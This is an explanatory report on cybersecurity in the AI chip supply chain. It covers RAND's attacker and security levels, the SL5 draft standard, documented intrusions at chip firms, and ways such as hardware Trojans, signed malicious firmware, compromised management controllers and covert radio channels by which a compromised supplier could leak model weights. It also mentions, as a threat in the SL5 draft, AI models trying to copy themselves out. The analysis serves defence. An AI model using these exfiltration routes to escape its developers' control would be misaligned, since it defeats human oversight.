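# Cybersecurity duties for AI chip designers, foundries and equipment makers

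## The companies behind AI chips and the attackers they face

Developers train and run large AI models on chips called AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). No company makes these chips alone. Nvidia, a chip designer, designs the circuits, writes the firmware (the low-level software that runs on a chip before any other software) and pays a foundry to manufacture the chips. The foundry for most leading accelerators is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which buys its machines from a small group of equipment makers, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

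The AI chip supply chain depends on so few firms that a break-in at one of them can harm customers worldwide, including AI developers who have no way to notice it. Cybersecurity duties are the requirements that governments, customers and standards bodies use to try to prevent this. Some come from statutes, some come from purchase contracts, and others are only proposals.

### One accelerator, from design file to data centre

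Over several years, a chip designer's engineers describe the chip's circuits in a specialised language, and software from firms such as Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens turns that description into a layout of billions of transistors. Some blocks of the chip come ready-made, under licence, from suppliers of intellectual property (IP) such as Arm. The designer ends up holding the complete plans, a private list of flaws it has yet to fix, and the secret signing key that chips use to recognise genuine firmware. An attacker with Nvidia's key, for example, could write malicious firmware that Nvidia's chips would accept. The software and IP suppliers hold less of this sensitive material, but their software runs on the designer's network and their IP blocks are built into the finished chip, and the designer can rarely inspect either in full.

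Engineers call the handover of the finished layout "tapeout". A mask maker then writes the layout onto photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer of the chip. Changing the circuits after tapeout requires new masks and months of delay. Large foundries make many of their own masks, and specialists such as Photronics make others. A mask shop has the full geometry of the chip on its computers, and an alteration made there would appear in every chip printed from the mask.

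The foundry prints the layers onto silicon wafers in a series of steps that takes months. TSMC holds the designs of competing firms such as Nvidia and AMD. It also holds its own process recipes, the settings and timings that determine whether a wafer yields working chips. A government that wants its own chip industry probably values the recipes more than any single design, because designs become outdated within a few years.

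Equipment makers build the machines that carry out every step of chip manufacturing, though they rarely handle the chips themselves. Each machine contains computers, sometimes running an operating system as old as the machine, and the equipment maker's engineers service it on site or over a remote connection. These computers are part of the factory's operational technology (OT), the systems that control machinery, as distinct from office IT. An attacker would want an equipment maker's machine designs (ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns), its control software and, above all, its service credentials, because one set of credentials may give access to many factories.

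Meanwhile a memory maker, in practice SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, produces the stacks of fast memory that hold a model while it runs. Its secrets are mostly manufacturing know-how. A packaging and test firm then joins the stacks to the processor. TSMC does much of this itself, and ASE and Amkor are the large independent firms. Testing is a sensitive stage because the test equipment can reach parts of the chip that customers never see. Designers may also use this stage to write a unique identity and secret keys into the root of trust, the part of the chip that its other security checks rely on. Anyone who copied those keys could pass off another device as the genuine chip.

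A server assembler such as Foxconn, Quanta or Supermicro mounts the accelerators on boards beside ordinary processors, network cards and a small management computer that lets operators control the server remotely. The assembler holds the firmware for that management computer and the system that distributes its updates. The server then goes to a data centre, where a cloud company or an AI developer loads a model onto it, and this is the first stage at which an attacker could steal a model.

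### What an attacker can do there

A break-in at one of these firms can do three kinds of damage. One is the theft of designs and know-how, the traditional aim of industrial espionage. Because the victim still has its own copy, it may not discover the theft for years, if ever. The theft helps rival chipmakers but does little direct harm to AI developers, unless the thief also gets a signing key or the designer's list of unfixed flaws, which can be used to attack chips already in use.

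When malware stops a factory's machines, staff notice within minutes. A long stoppage at TSMC would leave buyers everywhere short of chips, but it would not expose anyone's AI model.

Tampered products are the harm that affects AI developers most directly. The attacker alters the design, the mask, the firmware or a machine, so that customers install the weakness themselves. A malicious change to the circuits is called a hardware Trojan. Intelligence services have sold compromised equipment before. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, describes how the CIA and German intelligence covertly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and so gained access to the secrets of dozens of countries over several decades. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how outsiders might steal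 AI research methods, experts rated software supply-chain attacks as feasible for almost anyone. They rated hardware compromise as much harder for amateurs and lone professionals, because it requires physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long presence on site. This suggests a state attacker, meaning a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for one, with a large budget and years of patience.

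One intrusion can serve several purposes. For example, a spy who breaks into a foundry's production network to copy process recipes may also be able to stop the machines.

### Two kinds of duty

An enterprise security duty obliges a firm to protect its own networks, staff access and secrets. A product security duty obliges it to make what it sells resistant to attack and to keep it patched. For the three kinds of firm at the centre of this subject, typical examples would be these:

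| Firm | Enterprise security duty | Product security duty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Keep signing keys in dedicated hardware that no employee can operate alone | Build chips that reject unsigned firmware and can prove which firmware they are running (attestation) |
| Foundry | Wall off customers' design files from the office network and log who opens them | Deliver chips that match the customer's design, with records that would reveal a change on the way |
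| Equipment maker | Control which engineers hold credentials for customers' factories | Ship machines free of malware and supply security patches throughout their working life |

A firm can meet one duty and fail the other. A designer with an excellent internal network may still sell a chip with exploitable firmware, and even the best firmware checks offer little protection once the signing key has leaked. Compliance with the two duties is also checked differently. A buyer can test a chip or a machine in a laboratory, but only an auditor with access to the premises can judge how a firm protects its keys. For foundries, which manufacture other firms' designs, the two duties overlap, because whether a chip arrives unaltered depends largely on how well the foundry secures its own systems.

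### Why states want model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a trained model costs less than half a cent. Besides the weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which might be inferred from the weights. According to RAND, at least one leading model of its day, and arguably two, had leaked irretrievably by 2024.

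The developer also loses control of a stolen copy. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and model weights, pointed out that the thief can remove the safety training added before release. She expected sabotage to matter even between equals, because if two countries are close to automating AI research, each gains by quietly damaging the other's models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same concern, and its main case is a laboratory on the verge of fully automated AI research. At that point a model is valuable mostly for producing better models, and a foreign government has strong reasons to acquire it or to deny it to a rival.

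None of this applies to models whose weights the developer has published. For other models, chip firms matter because the weights are loaded onto their products, even though the firms normally hold no weights.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to advance towards a model's weights. The list runs from unpatched software through bribery to military takeover of a data centre. Supply-chain attacks form one of its nine categories, and the researchers count GPUs and the code embedded in chips among the possible targets. Experts then scored how feasible each vector was, from 1 to 5, for five classes of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions of these "operational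 capacity" (OC) classes, and each has a matching security level (SL):

| Class | Size of the operation | Budget up to | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders with less money but real access | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
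| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, with access that a state has built over decades | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5 |

The bottom two rows of the table describe state attackers. The leading cyber powers can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* lists hackers, saboteurs, surveillance specialists, logistics planners and human agents among the staff of an organisation that runs such operations. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, told the outlet that a national AI project would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with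 its own AI project, such as China.

The scheme introduces each defence at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for feasibility on the corresponding attack vector. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them. The definition of SL5 is also more tentative than that of SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones.

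More of RAND's scheme concerns suppliers and hardware at the higher security levels. At SL3, the AI developer buys servers and other devices only from providers it has reviewed and found relatively secure, and avoids firms accused of espionage. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must show that its security is comparable to the developer's own. Read strictly, this requirement covers Nvidia, whose drivers run close to the weights, but not ASML. However, RAND also describes SL3 as monitoring and securing the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

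Under SL4, developers can no longer assume that software or general-purpose hardware is trustworthy at critical points. They must obtain a source-code audit of all hardware in their devices and confirm that it is secure, which they could hardly do for an accelerator without its designer's cooperation. They must also protect the weights with confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data hidden from the rest of the machine during processing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was valuable, but in mid-2024 they considered it not yet ready for production.

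SL5 requires a developer to make its own hardware or buy it from an extremely reliable source, and to obtain formal verification, a mathematical proof of correct behaviour, for key components. OpenAI and Anthropic own no chip factories, so they can meet the first requirement only if their suppliers are reliable enough. In 2024, RAND judged that developers could not yet achieve SL5 and expected that they would need help from the national security community.

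These levels are only informed judgement. The scores approximate the centre of expert opinion, and experts disagreed most about the subjects that matter here, supply-chain attacks and the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offered the levels as a benchmark for AI companies, without a compliance regime, and placed no direct obligation on chip designers, foundries or equipment makers.

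### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has made the most detailed attempt to turn the top level into requirements. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology. In May 2025 it had around 40 members, and Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. By March 2026, when she and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard, about 100 engineers and security specialists were working on the technical side, and a separate group of executives included chip providers. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with the caveat that being named does not signify endorsement.

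The group wants laboratories to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of switching to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to adopt it now. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings, isolated networks and new hardware. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay adds guidance and specific values without changing the catalogue's text, so an organisation already using the catalogue can see what SL5 would change.

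Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. RAND considered only theft or imitation of model weights, but they also want to protect research, training data and model outputs, and to guard against sabotage and loss of service. They include AI models that might try to copy themselves out among the threats, though this version has no measures specific to them.

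The draft addresses AI laboratories and affects chip companies through what the laboratories buy. Contracts for accelerators are to specify security features that the designer must build in before tapeout, which is in effect a product security duty. Requirements reach firms further up the supply chain through flow-down terms, which oblige a supplier to impose the same requirements on its own suppliers. The draft extends due diligence to "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". The direct supplier is the third party, so if a laboratory bought directly from Nvidia, TSMC would be the fourth party and ASML the fifth.

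## Recorded intrusions into chip companies

Most of the chip-company break-ins that become public are the work of criminals who want a ransom. Spies and disloyal employees account for a smaller number, although their thefts tend to be more valuable. In the main cases below, the victim, a court or the investigators have confirmed what happened:

| Victim | Type of firm | Period | Way in | Main harm |
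|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Foundry | 2018 | Virus on a newly delivered machine | Stoppage |
| NXP and several Taiwanese companies | Chip designers and manufacturers | About 2017 to 2020 | Employees' logins | Theft of chip designs |
| Nvidia | Chip designer | 2022 | Extortion gang | Theft of source code and signing certificates |
| MKS Instruments | Supplier to equipment makers | 2023 | Ransomware | Stoppage |
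| TSMC | Foundry | 2023 to 2025 | Engineers recruited by a former colleague | Theft of process know-how |
| Advantest | Maker of chip-testing equipment | 2026 | Ransomware | Theft of personal data |

All of these incidents are thefts or stoppages. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an attacker altering an AI accelerator during design or manufacture.

### Stopped factories

On 3 August 2018, a variant of the WannaCry virus began disabling computers and manufacturing tools at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A company spokesperson said a new tool had arrived with the virus already on it. According to Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, several factories halted production, and TSMC needed three days to recover about 80% of the affected equipment. The company put its losses for the quarter at nearly $84 million.

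TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the WannaCry outbreak "purely our negligence" and did not suspect hacking. WannaCry spreads by itself through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched more than a year earlier, but factory machines often go without updates for years. The supplier failed in a product security duty by shipping an infected machine, and TSMC failed in an enterprise security duty by connecting it to the network. The industry later wrote a security standard for factory equipment.

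MKS Instruments, an American company that makes vacuum, power and laser components for chipmaking machines, discovered a deliberate ransomware attack on its systems on 3 February 2023. It suspended work at some sites and estimated that the attack would reduce its revenue that quarter by at least $200 million. No intruder entered the network of its customer Applied Materials, one of the largest equipment makers, but Applied then told investors that a cyberattack on a supplier would reduce its own sales by about $250 million in the quarter to April.

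### Theft for ransom

Nvidia discovered intruders in its network on 23 February 2022. A gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have copied a terabyte of data. It demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its gaming cards and publish its drivers, the software a computer uses to operate a graphics card. Nvidia confirmed that the gang had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information.

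In 2022, the Lapsus$ gang published Nvidia source code and two of the certificates that Nvidia had used to mark its Windows software as genuine. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to disguise malware. Nvidia's chips check their own firmware with different keys, whose theft would have been more serious for AI developers. In 2023, a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the gang's attacks, so Nvidia's defences had failed against attackers far less capable than a state.

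In December 2026 another gang, INC Ransom, claimed to have stolen 650 GB from Nvidia, including server firmware and debugging material, and plans for its Vera Rubin platform. Nvidia had not confirmed the theft when Cybernews published *Nvidia hit by hackers*. The gang posted 25 screenshots, some with "NVIDIA Confidential" watermarks, and the material mentions Ingrasys, one of Nvidia's suppliers. If the files are genuine, they may have come from a supplier's network, since server makers need much of this documentation.

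Other gangs have stolen mostly personal data. Advantest, a Japanese company that makes machines for testing finished chips, noticed unusual activity on 15 February 2026. Its early findings suggested that an outsider had entered parts of its network and deployed ransomware, according to Help Net Security's *Japanese chip-testing toolmaker Advantest suffers ransomware attack* (2026). Nearly eight months later, the company began telling individuals that the hackers had stolen their personal information, according to Kovacs's *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack* (2026). An intruder who reached the software of Advantest's test machines could do much greater harm, but neither report mentions any sign of that.

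TSMC lost employee data in November 2026 without any known break-in at TSMC itself. A seller on a criminal forum offered what he said were 46,000 employee records, including bank details, for three bitcoins, or about $200,000. *TSMC confirms employee data breach tied to cloud service provider* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company matched the data to records held by one of its cloud providers. TSMC said the data was unrelated to its operations or customers. A few weeks later, the server assembler Foxconn confirmed that hackers had entered some of its servers. *Foxconn Confirms Server Hack Amid $15 Million Extortion Attempt* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the gang responsible claimed to have 55 GB of employee and supplier data. Spies can also use lists of staff and suppliers to decide whom to approach.

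### Espionage over the network

State-linked intruders are quieter and stay longer. In 2020 the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft described a group it called Chimera, which had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies over the previous two years and stolen chip designs and source code. CyCraft did not name the victims. It linked the group to China partly because the hackers worked mainland Chinese hours and took mainland holidays off. That schedule is suggestive evidence, but a careful attacker from elsewhere could fake it.

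Chimera also entered NXP, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars, phones and passports. The intruders reportedly used employee details from earlier leaks at other companies to guess passwords. They remained undetected for more than two years and stole chip designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks target Taiwan semiconductor industry*. The public learned of the breach only in late 2023, more than three years after NXP found it. NXP said it had suffered no material damage. That may be true of its accounts, but the damage from a stolen design depends on what a competitor does with it, and NXP has no good way to measure that.

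In 2025, the security firm Proofpoint reported that at least three previously unknown groups, which it linked to China, had targeted 15 to 20 organisations between March and June of that year. The targets included companies that design, make and test chips in Taiwan. One group posed as job seekers and sent infected CVs from hijacked Taiwanese university accounts. Another posed as an invented investment firm to approach financial analysts who follow the industry. Proofpoint thought the motive was most likely espionage. Tom's Hardware notes that Reuters could not establish whether any of the attacks had succeeded, so the campaign is evidence of Chinese interest but not of theft.

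The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 has found that such attackers often go through smaller suppliers with weaker defences. In June 2025, for example, a China-linked group sent phishing emails to a chemical company that chipmakers depend on. The attempts have since spread beyond Taiwan. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) reported another campaign in November 2026.

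### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

The best-documented theft from a foundry did not require hacking. Chen Li-ming had worked at TSMC's Fab 12 as a yield engineer, trying to raise the share of usable chips on each wafer. He then joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which sells machines to TSMC. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced at the time.

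He wanted to know how etching machines, which carve the circuit pattern into the wafer, performed in that process. Tokyo Electron could use this information to improve its machines and win more of TSMC's orders. His contacts, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, had legitimate access to the files, which Chen Li-ming photographed. He also received files from a third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, who had opened documents on the 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process that TSMC was still developing. The judge believed that Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to do better at his job, according to The Independent's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026). Neither the prosecutors nor the court described him as working for a foreign government.

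TSMC's internal monitoring eventually detected "abnormal access" to confidential files, and the company filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025. Investigators carried out searches and interviews later that month. They found that the subsidiary's cloud storage held TSMC material on manufacturing below 14 nanometres, which Taiwanese law classes as a national core key technology. The case therefore fell under the National Security Act, which carries much heavier penalties than ordinary trade-secret law.

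A Tokyo Electron employee, Lu Yi-yin, had meanwhile deleted images that Chen had taken. According to Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*, Lu later found that the files had been restored by unknown means and told her employer, which informed the investigators.

The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its verdict on 27 April 2026:

| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
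|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee who destroyed evidence | 10 months, suspended, and a payment of NT$1 million |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Employer | Fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended on conditions |

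Wu and Ko received shorter sentences because they had confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness. The company had to pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million within a year to keep its fine suspended. Prosecutors had asked for NT$120 million, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), so the court imposed more than they sought. All the defendants could appeal. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the sentences of Chen Li-ming and one other defendant in late July, according to IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026).

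No company had previously been convicted under the act. The court held the subsidiary liable because it had "failed to properly fulfil its corporate social responsibility in supervising its employees", as quoted in ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. It did not find that Tokyo Electron had organised the theft. The ruling gives equipment makers a legal reason to check what their staff bring in from customers, although $4.8 million is small for a group with annual sales of more than ¥2 trillion. TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than the subsidiary and its Japanese parent.

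Firewalls and software patches could not have prevented this leak, because the engineers were allowed to see the files and photographing a screen sends nothing over the company's network. Access logs revealed the leak, but only after the requests had gone on for up to two years. Stricter limits on which engineers could open which files might have reduced the loss.

### Recruits and confidants

States can also recruit insiders. In July 2025, a Dutch court sentenced a former employee of ASML and NXP to three years in prison for stealing technical information, some of it about chip production, and sharing it with a contact in Russia. Dutch prosecutors said he had also been in touch with the FSB, the Russian security service. Taiwan's National Security Bureau reports that China uses indirect channels to recruit chip engineers and obtain technology, according to The Decoder's *China actively targeting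 Taiwan's chip talent and technology, security report says*.

The most prominent case of 2026, which so far consists of allegations, concerns Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In November, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang to gather information about him, Nvidia and the American AI industry. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. She and Jensen Huang are not related, but they had a romantic relationship that he says began in late 2024 and lasted about a year.

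The evidence is not public, and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The US attorney general said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not yet concluded whether she was a spy. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* cites CNN as reporting that people familiar with the matter disagreed about the strength of the evidence. China denies the allegation. According to National Herald's *From affair to espionage concerns*, Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised, and opened an independent inquiry.

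Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he had never suspected her of intelligence links and did not believe he had given her sensitive information. He confirmed that she had asked him for a job at Nvidia and that he had his staff speak to her, but the company did not hire her. His security clearance requires him to report foreign contacts, yet he said his lawyers had told him he did not have to disclose the relationship, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Even if the allegation proves false, the case shows a gap in enterprise security, since rules on staff access do little when the person at risk is the chief executive.

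### Why nobody has confirmed an altered accelerator

The closest thing to a public tampering case is an accusation against Nvidia itself. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over what it deemed serious security vulnerabilities in the H20, an accelerator designed to meet American export restrictions. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips but did not elaborate, according to Business Standard's *China summons Nvidia over H20 chip security after US trade deal talks*. Nvidia says its chips have no backdoors. The accusation is weak without technical evidence, because China was in trade talks with the United States at the time and had reasons to favour its own chipmakers.

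In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny spy chips on the circuit boards of Supermicro servers. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board since.

Perhaps tampering really is rare. Chimera got into NXP with passwords, and Chen Li-ming asked his friends, so an attacker who wants secrets has little need to alter a chip. Changing the circuits requires scarce experts and access to the design or the masks, and a mistake could ruin the chips and prompt an investigation. Model weights have been worth such an effort for only a few years.

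But tampering may also go undetected. NXP took more than two years to notice intruders who were copying files from its network, whereas a hardware Trojan can stay inactive until the attacker needs it. To find one, a laboratory may have to strip a chip layer by layer and compare it with the original design, which the buyer does not have.

Victims do not always disclose intrusions. Analog Devices, an American chipmaker, kept quiet about a break-in until the hackers announced it, according to the Russian report *Чиповый гигант Analog Devices долго молчал о взломе* (Antipov, 2026). Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. The Crypto AG operation stayed secret for decades, and only Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment in transit and implanted surveillance tools in it.

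Counts of ordinary intrusions also leave out those nobody has detected. The security firm Trellix detected 41.4% less Chinese state activity between April and September 2026 than in the preceding period, but warned that lower detections "do not necessarily mean a lower threat". Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* cites a China-linked group that spent more than four years inside an Asian telecoms company before anyone found it.

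The lack of a known case is stronger evidence against tampering if tampering would probably have become public. As an illustration with invented numbers, an analyst might start with a 10% estimate that some state has altered AI accelerators. If such an operation had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the lack of a known case should lower the estimate to about 9%. If it had an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to about 2%. An altered photomask would also affect chips sold to rival governments with good laboratories, so the lack of a known case is fair evidence against tampering on that scale. Altering the firmware or circuit boards of a single shipment to one AI developer would leave far fewer copies to find, so the lack of a known case is almost no evidence against such an attack.

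## How a compromised supplier could expose model weights

An attacker who breaks into a supplier to steal model weights still has to read them inside the AI developer's data centre and send them out. Developers can encrypt weights on disk and as they travel between machines, but an accelerator normally computes with unencrypted weights. An attacker therefore gains most from a weakness in the accelerator or in the server that sends it data.

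A weakness that exposes model weights could come from an altered circuit, malicious firmware, a corrupted server component or a flaw found in stolen design documents. An attacker could also reach a foundry through an equipment maker, although that is by far the longest route.

### Moving terabytes unnoticed

The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, according to RAND. In an ordinary data centre, a thief could hide them in the outgoing traffic of a service with millions of users. At 10 megabytes per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 28 hours.

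The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would have developers keep model weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. Hardware at the boundary would limit how much data can leave per second. With a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, an enclave could still send out about 16,000 words of English every second, but copying out a one-terabyte model would take almost four months.

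The cap works even when nobody notices the theft, but it assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs the developer needs to send. It also does little to protect small secrets such as encryption keys, which are typically only 32 bytes long. Under the draft, larger files travel between enclaves on encrypted drives, so an attacker who had stolen one would need only its key to read the files.

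### An altered circuit

To add a hardware Trojan, an attacker must control the chip's design before tapeout, a circuit block the designer buys from another company, the photomasks, or a stage of manufacture. The Trojan then sits beneath the firmware and all software. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacture can bypass every other security mechanism on the chip.

A hardware Trojan in an accelerator would still have to get the weights out of the data center. An accelerator usually connects to outside networks through the server and its network cards, so the Trojan would have to hide the data in the server's normal traffic or work with another compromised component. The attacker would also have to plan years ahead, because designers fix the circuits long before anyone trains the models that will run on them. Developers split a very large model across many accelerators,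 so each chip holds only part of it. A state attacker might instead use a simpler Trojan that weakens the chip's memory protection or leaks its keys, then steal the weights later by other means.

Researchers at Sorbonne University in Paris have shown that altered hardware can leak model weights. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025), Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues modified a Wi-Fi device so that each burst of its normal traffic secretly carried one byte of a model. An eavesdropper with a special receiver could collect the bytes from 30 to 50 metres away indoors. The largest model they tested, a 22-megabyte image classifier, took just under two hours to leak at about 3,105 bytes per second. With a weaker signal, the eavesdropper would have to record nine copies to correct the errors, which would take about 18 hours.

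The prototype's circuit board had no room for an AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They also assumed the attacker already knew the model's architecture.

The attack would not transfer directly to a data centre. Data-centre accelerators have no Wi-Fi radio, and at the Sorbonne team's speed a one-terabyte model would take about ten years to leak. The SL5 draft also bans wireless devices from rooms that hold weights and requires racks with shielding that weakens radio signals by a factor of ten billion. But the same channel could leak a 32-byte key in about a hundredth of a second, and earlier researchers mostly used such channels to steal keys.

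The Sorbonne results on detection are more relevant to data centres. The Trojan increased the device's use of logic circuits by about 1% and did not appreciably change its power consumption. The error rate at the intended Wi-Fi receiver was also no higher than usual. Software trained on recordings of known hidden channels can recognise this one, but Barbaza and colleagues expect such software to be unreliable against a new type.

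*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that sabotages a model instead of stealing it. A customer gives a finished model to an untrusted manufacturer, which puts it on a custom chip for a small device. The manufacturer adjusts up to three of the model's artificial neurons so that they react strongly to a particular mark in an image. A Trojan on the chip detects the reaction and changes the model's answer. The attack worked every time on three standard sets of test images. The model gives correct answers on any other hardware, so tests of the model alone find nothing wrong.

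The HAMLOCK attack does not involve stealing weights, because the manufacturer already has them. The paper also excludes commercial GPUs. Nvidia sells the same accelerators to many customers and does not normally receive their models, so it would be much harder for someone at Nvidia or TSMC to match a Trojan to particular neurons. HAMLOCK does show that a clean test result for a model is little evidence that the chip that will run it is safe. Amgain and colleagues call their Trojan practically impossible to detect because it adds as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use, but they ran no hardware detection tests.

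Some attackers may still prefer sabotage to theft. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) argue that attackers are shifting from breaking into networks to manipulating what AI systems produce, for example by slowing them down or making them less accurate.

A buyer has little chance of finding a well-made Trojan. Under the SL5 draft, a laboratory tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware and keep the server out of protected memory. An accelerator whose Trojan stayed inactive during the test would pass. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) describes a talk by Ankur Srivastava of the University of Maryland on Trojans that stay inactive until an input contains the attacker's secret code.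 A tester is less likely to activate a Trojan by chance when its trigger is rare.

### Malicious firmware with a genuine signature

An attacker with a chip designer's stolen signing key can pass off malicious firmware as the designer's own. This method is familiar in ordinary computing, and RAND cites hundreds of malicious programs that relied on signing keys stolen from Microsoft.

Attackers can also misuse a signing key without stealing it. In the attack on the American software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, the intruders inserted their code into a routine update before the company signed and distributed it. According to RAND, the attack affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon.

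Malicious firmware on an accelerator could read the chip's memory or switch off its protections. The attacker must first deliver the firmware, either through the designer's own update system or by using access already gained inside the data centre, and must then get the weights past any limit on outgoing data. If the AI developer checks the chip's attestation, that check should reveal firmware the designer never released, so the attacker would have to defeat it too, perhaps by stealing the keys used for attestation.

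The designer may never learn that someone has copied a signing key. Malicious firmware signed with that key is easier to detect, because anyone who can read the firmware from a chip can compare it with the official release. An attacker therefore has reason to use a stolen key against only a few valuable targets.

A stolen signing key could affect every chip in a model line at once, including chips installed years ago, because a designer typically uses one key or a small set of keys for the whole line. An altered photomask affects every chip printed from it after the change, but none sold before the alteration. A physical implant affects only the units that someone has opened, so an attacker would have to tamper with 10,000 servers individually to compromise them all.

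Reaching many machines matters less for theft than for sabotage. A thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, and each group of servers running the model holds one, so tampering with a few servers on their way to the right customer could be enough. The stolen key is more useful to an attacker who does not yet know which data centre to target, or who wants to disable many at once.

A stolen key is harder to recover from than an implant in a server. A data centre can remove the affected server, but a chip designer can cancel the key only if it built the chips to accept a replacement.

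### A compromised server component

A server's management computer is called a baseboard management controller. To compromise it, an attacker must either control its firmware, through the server assembler or the firmware supplier, or intercept the server during shipping.

The controller works even when the rest of the server is switched off. It can often replace other firmware in the machine, and it usually has its own network connection, which an attacker could use to send the weights out. It does not normally have direct access to the accelerator's memory, so the attacker would have to move from the controller to the server's main processor, which handles the weights on their way to the accelerator.

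Confidential computing should stop the attacker there, but it has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. They want the accelerator to do both itself, so that it remains secure even if an attacker has taken over the rest of the server. Current accelerators also cannot prevent someone from combining permitted operations to copy data out.

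Commercial confidential computing is generally not guaranteed to protect against physical attacks. Smith and Ingram describe how someone with physical access can recover whole models from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the connection between a server's processor and its accelerators. An implant on the circuit board might be able to do the same.

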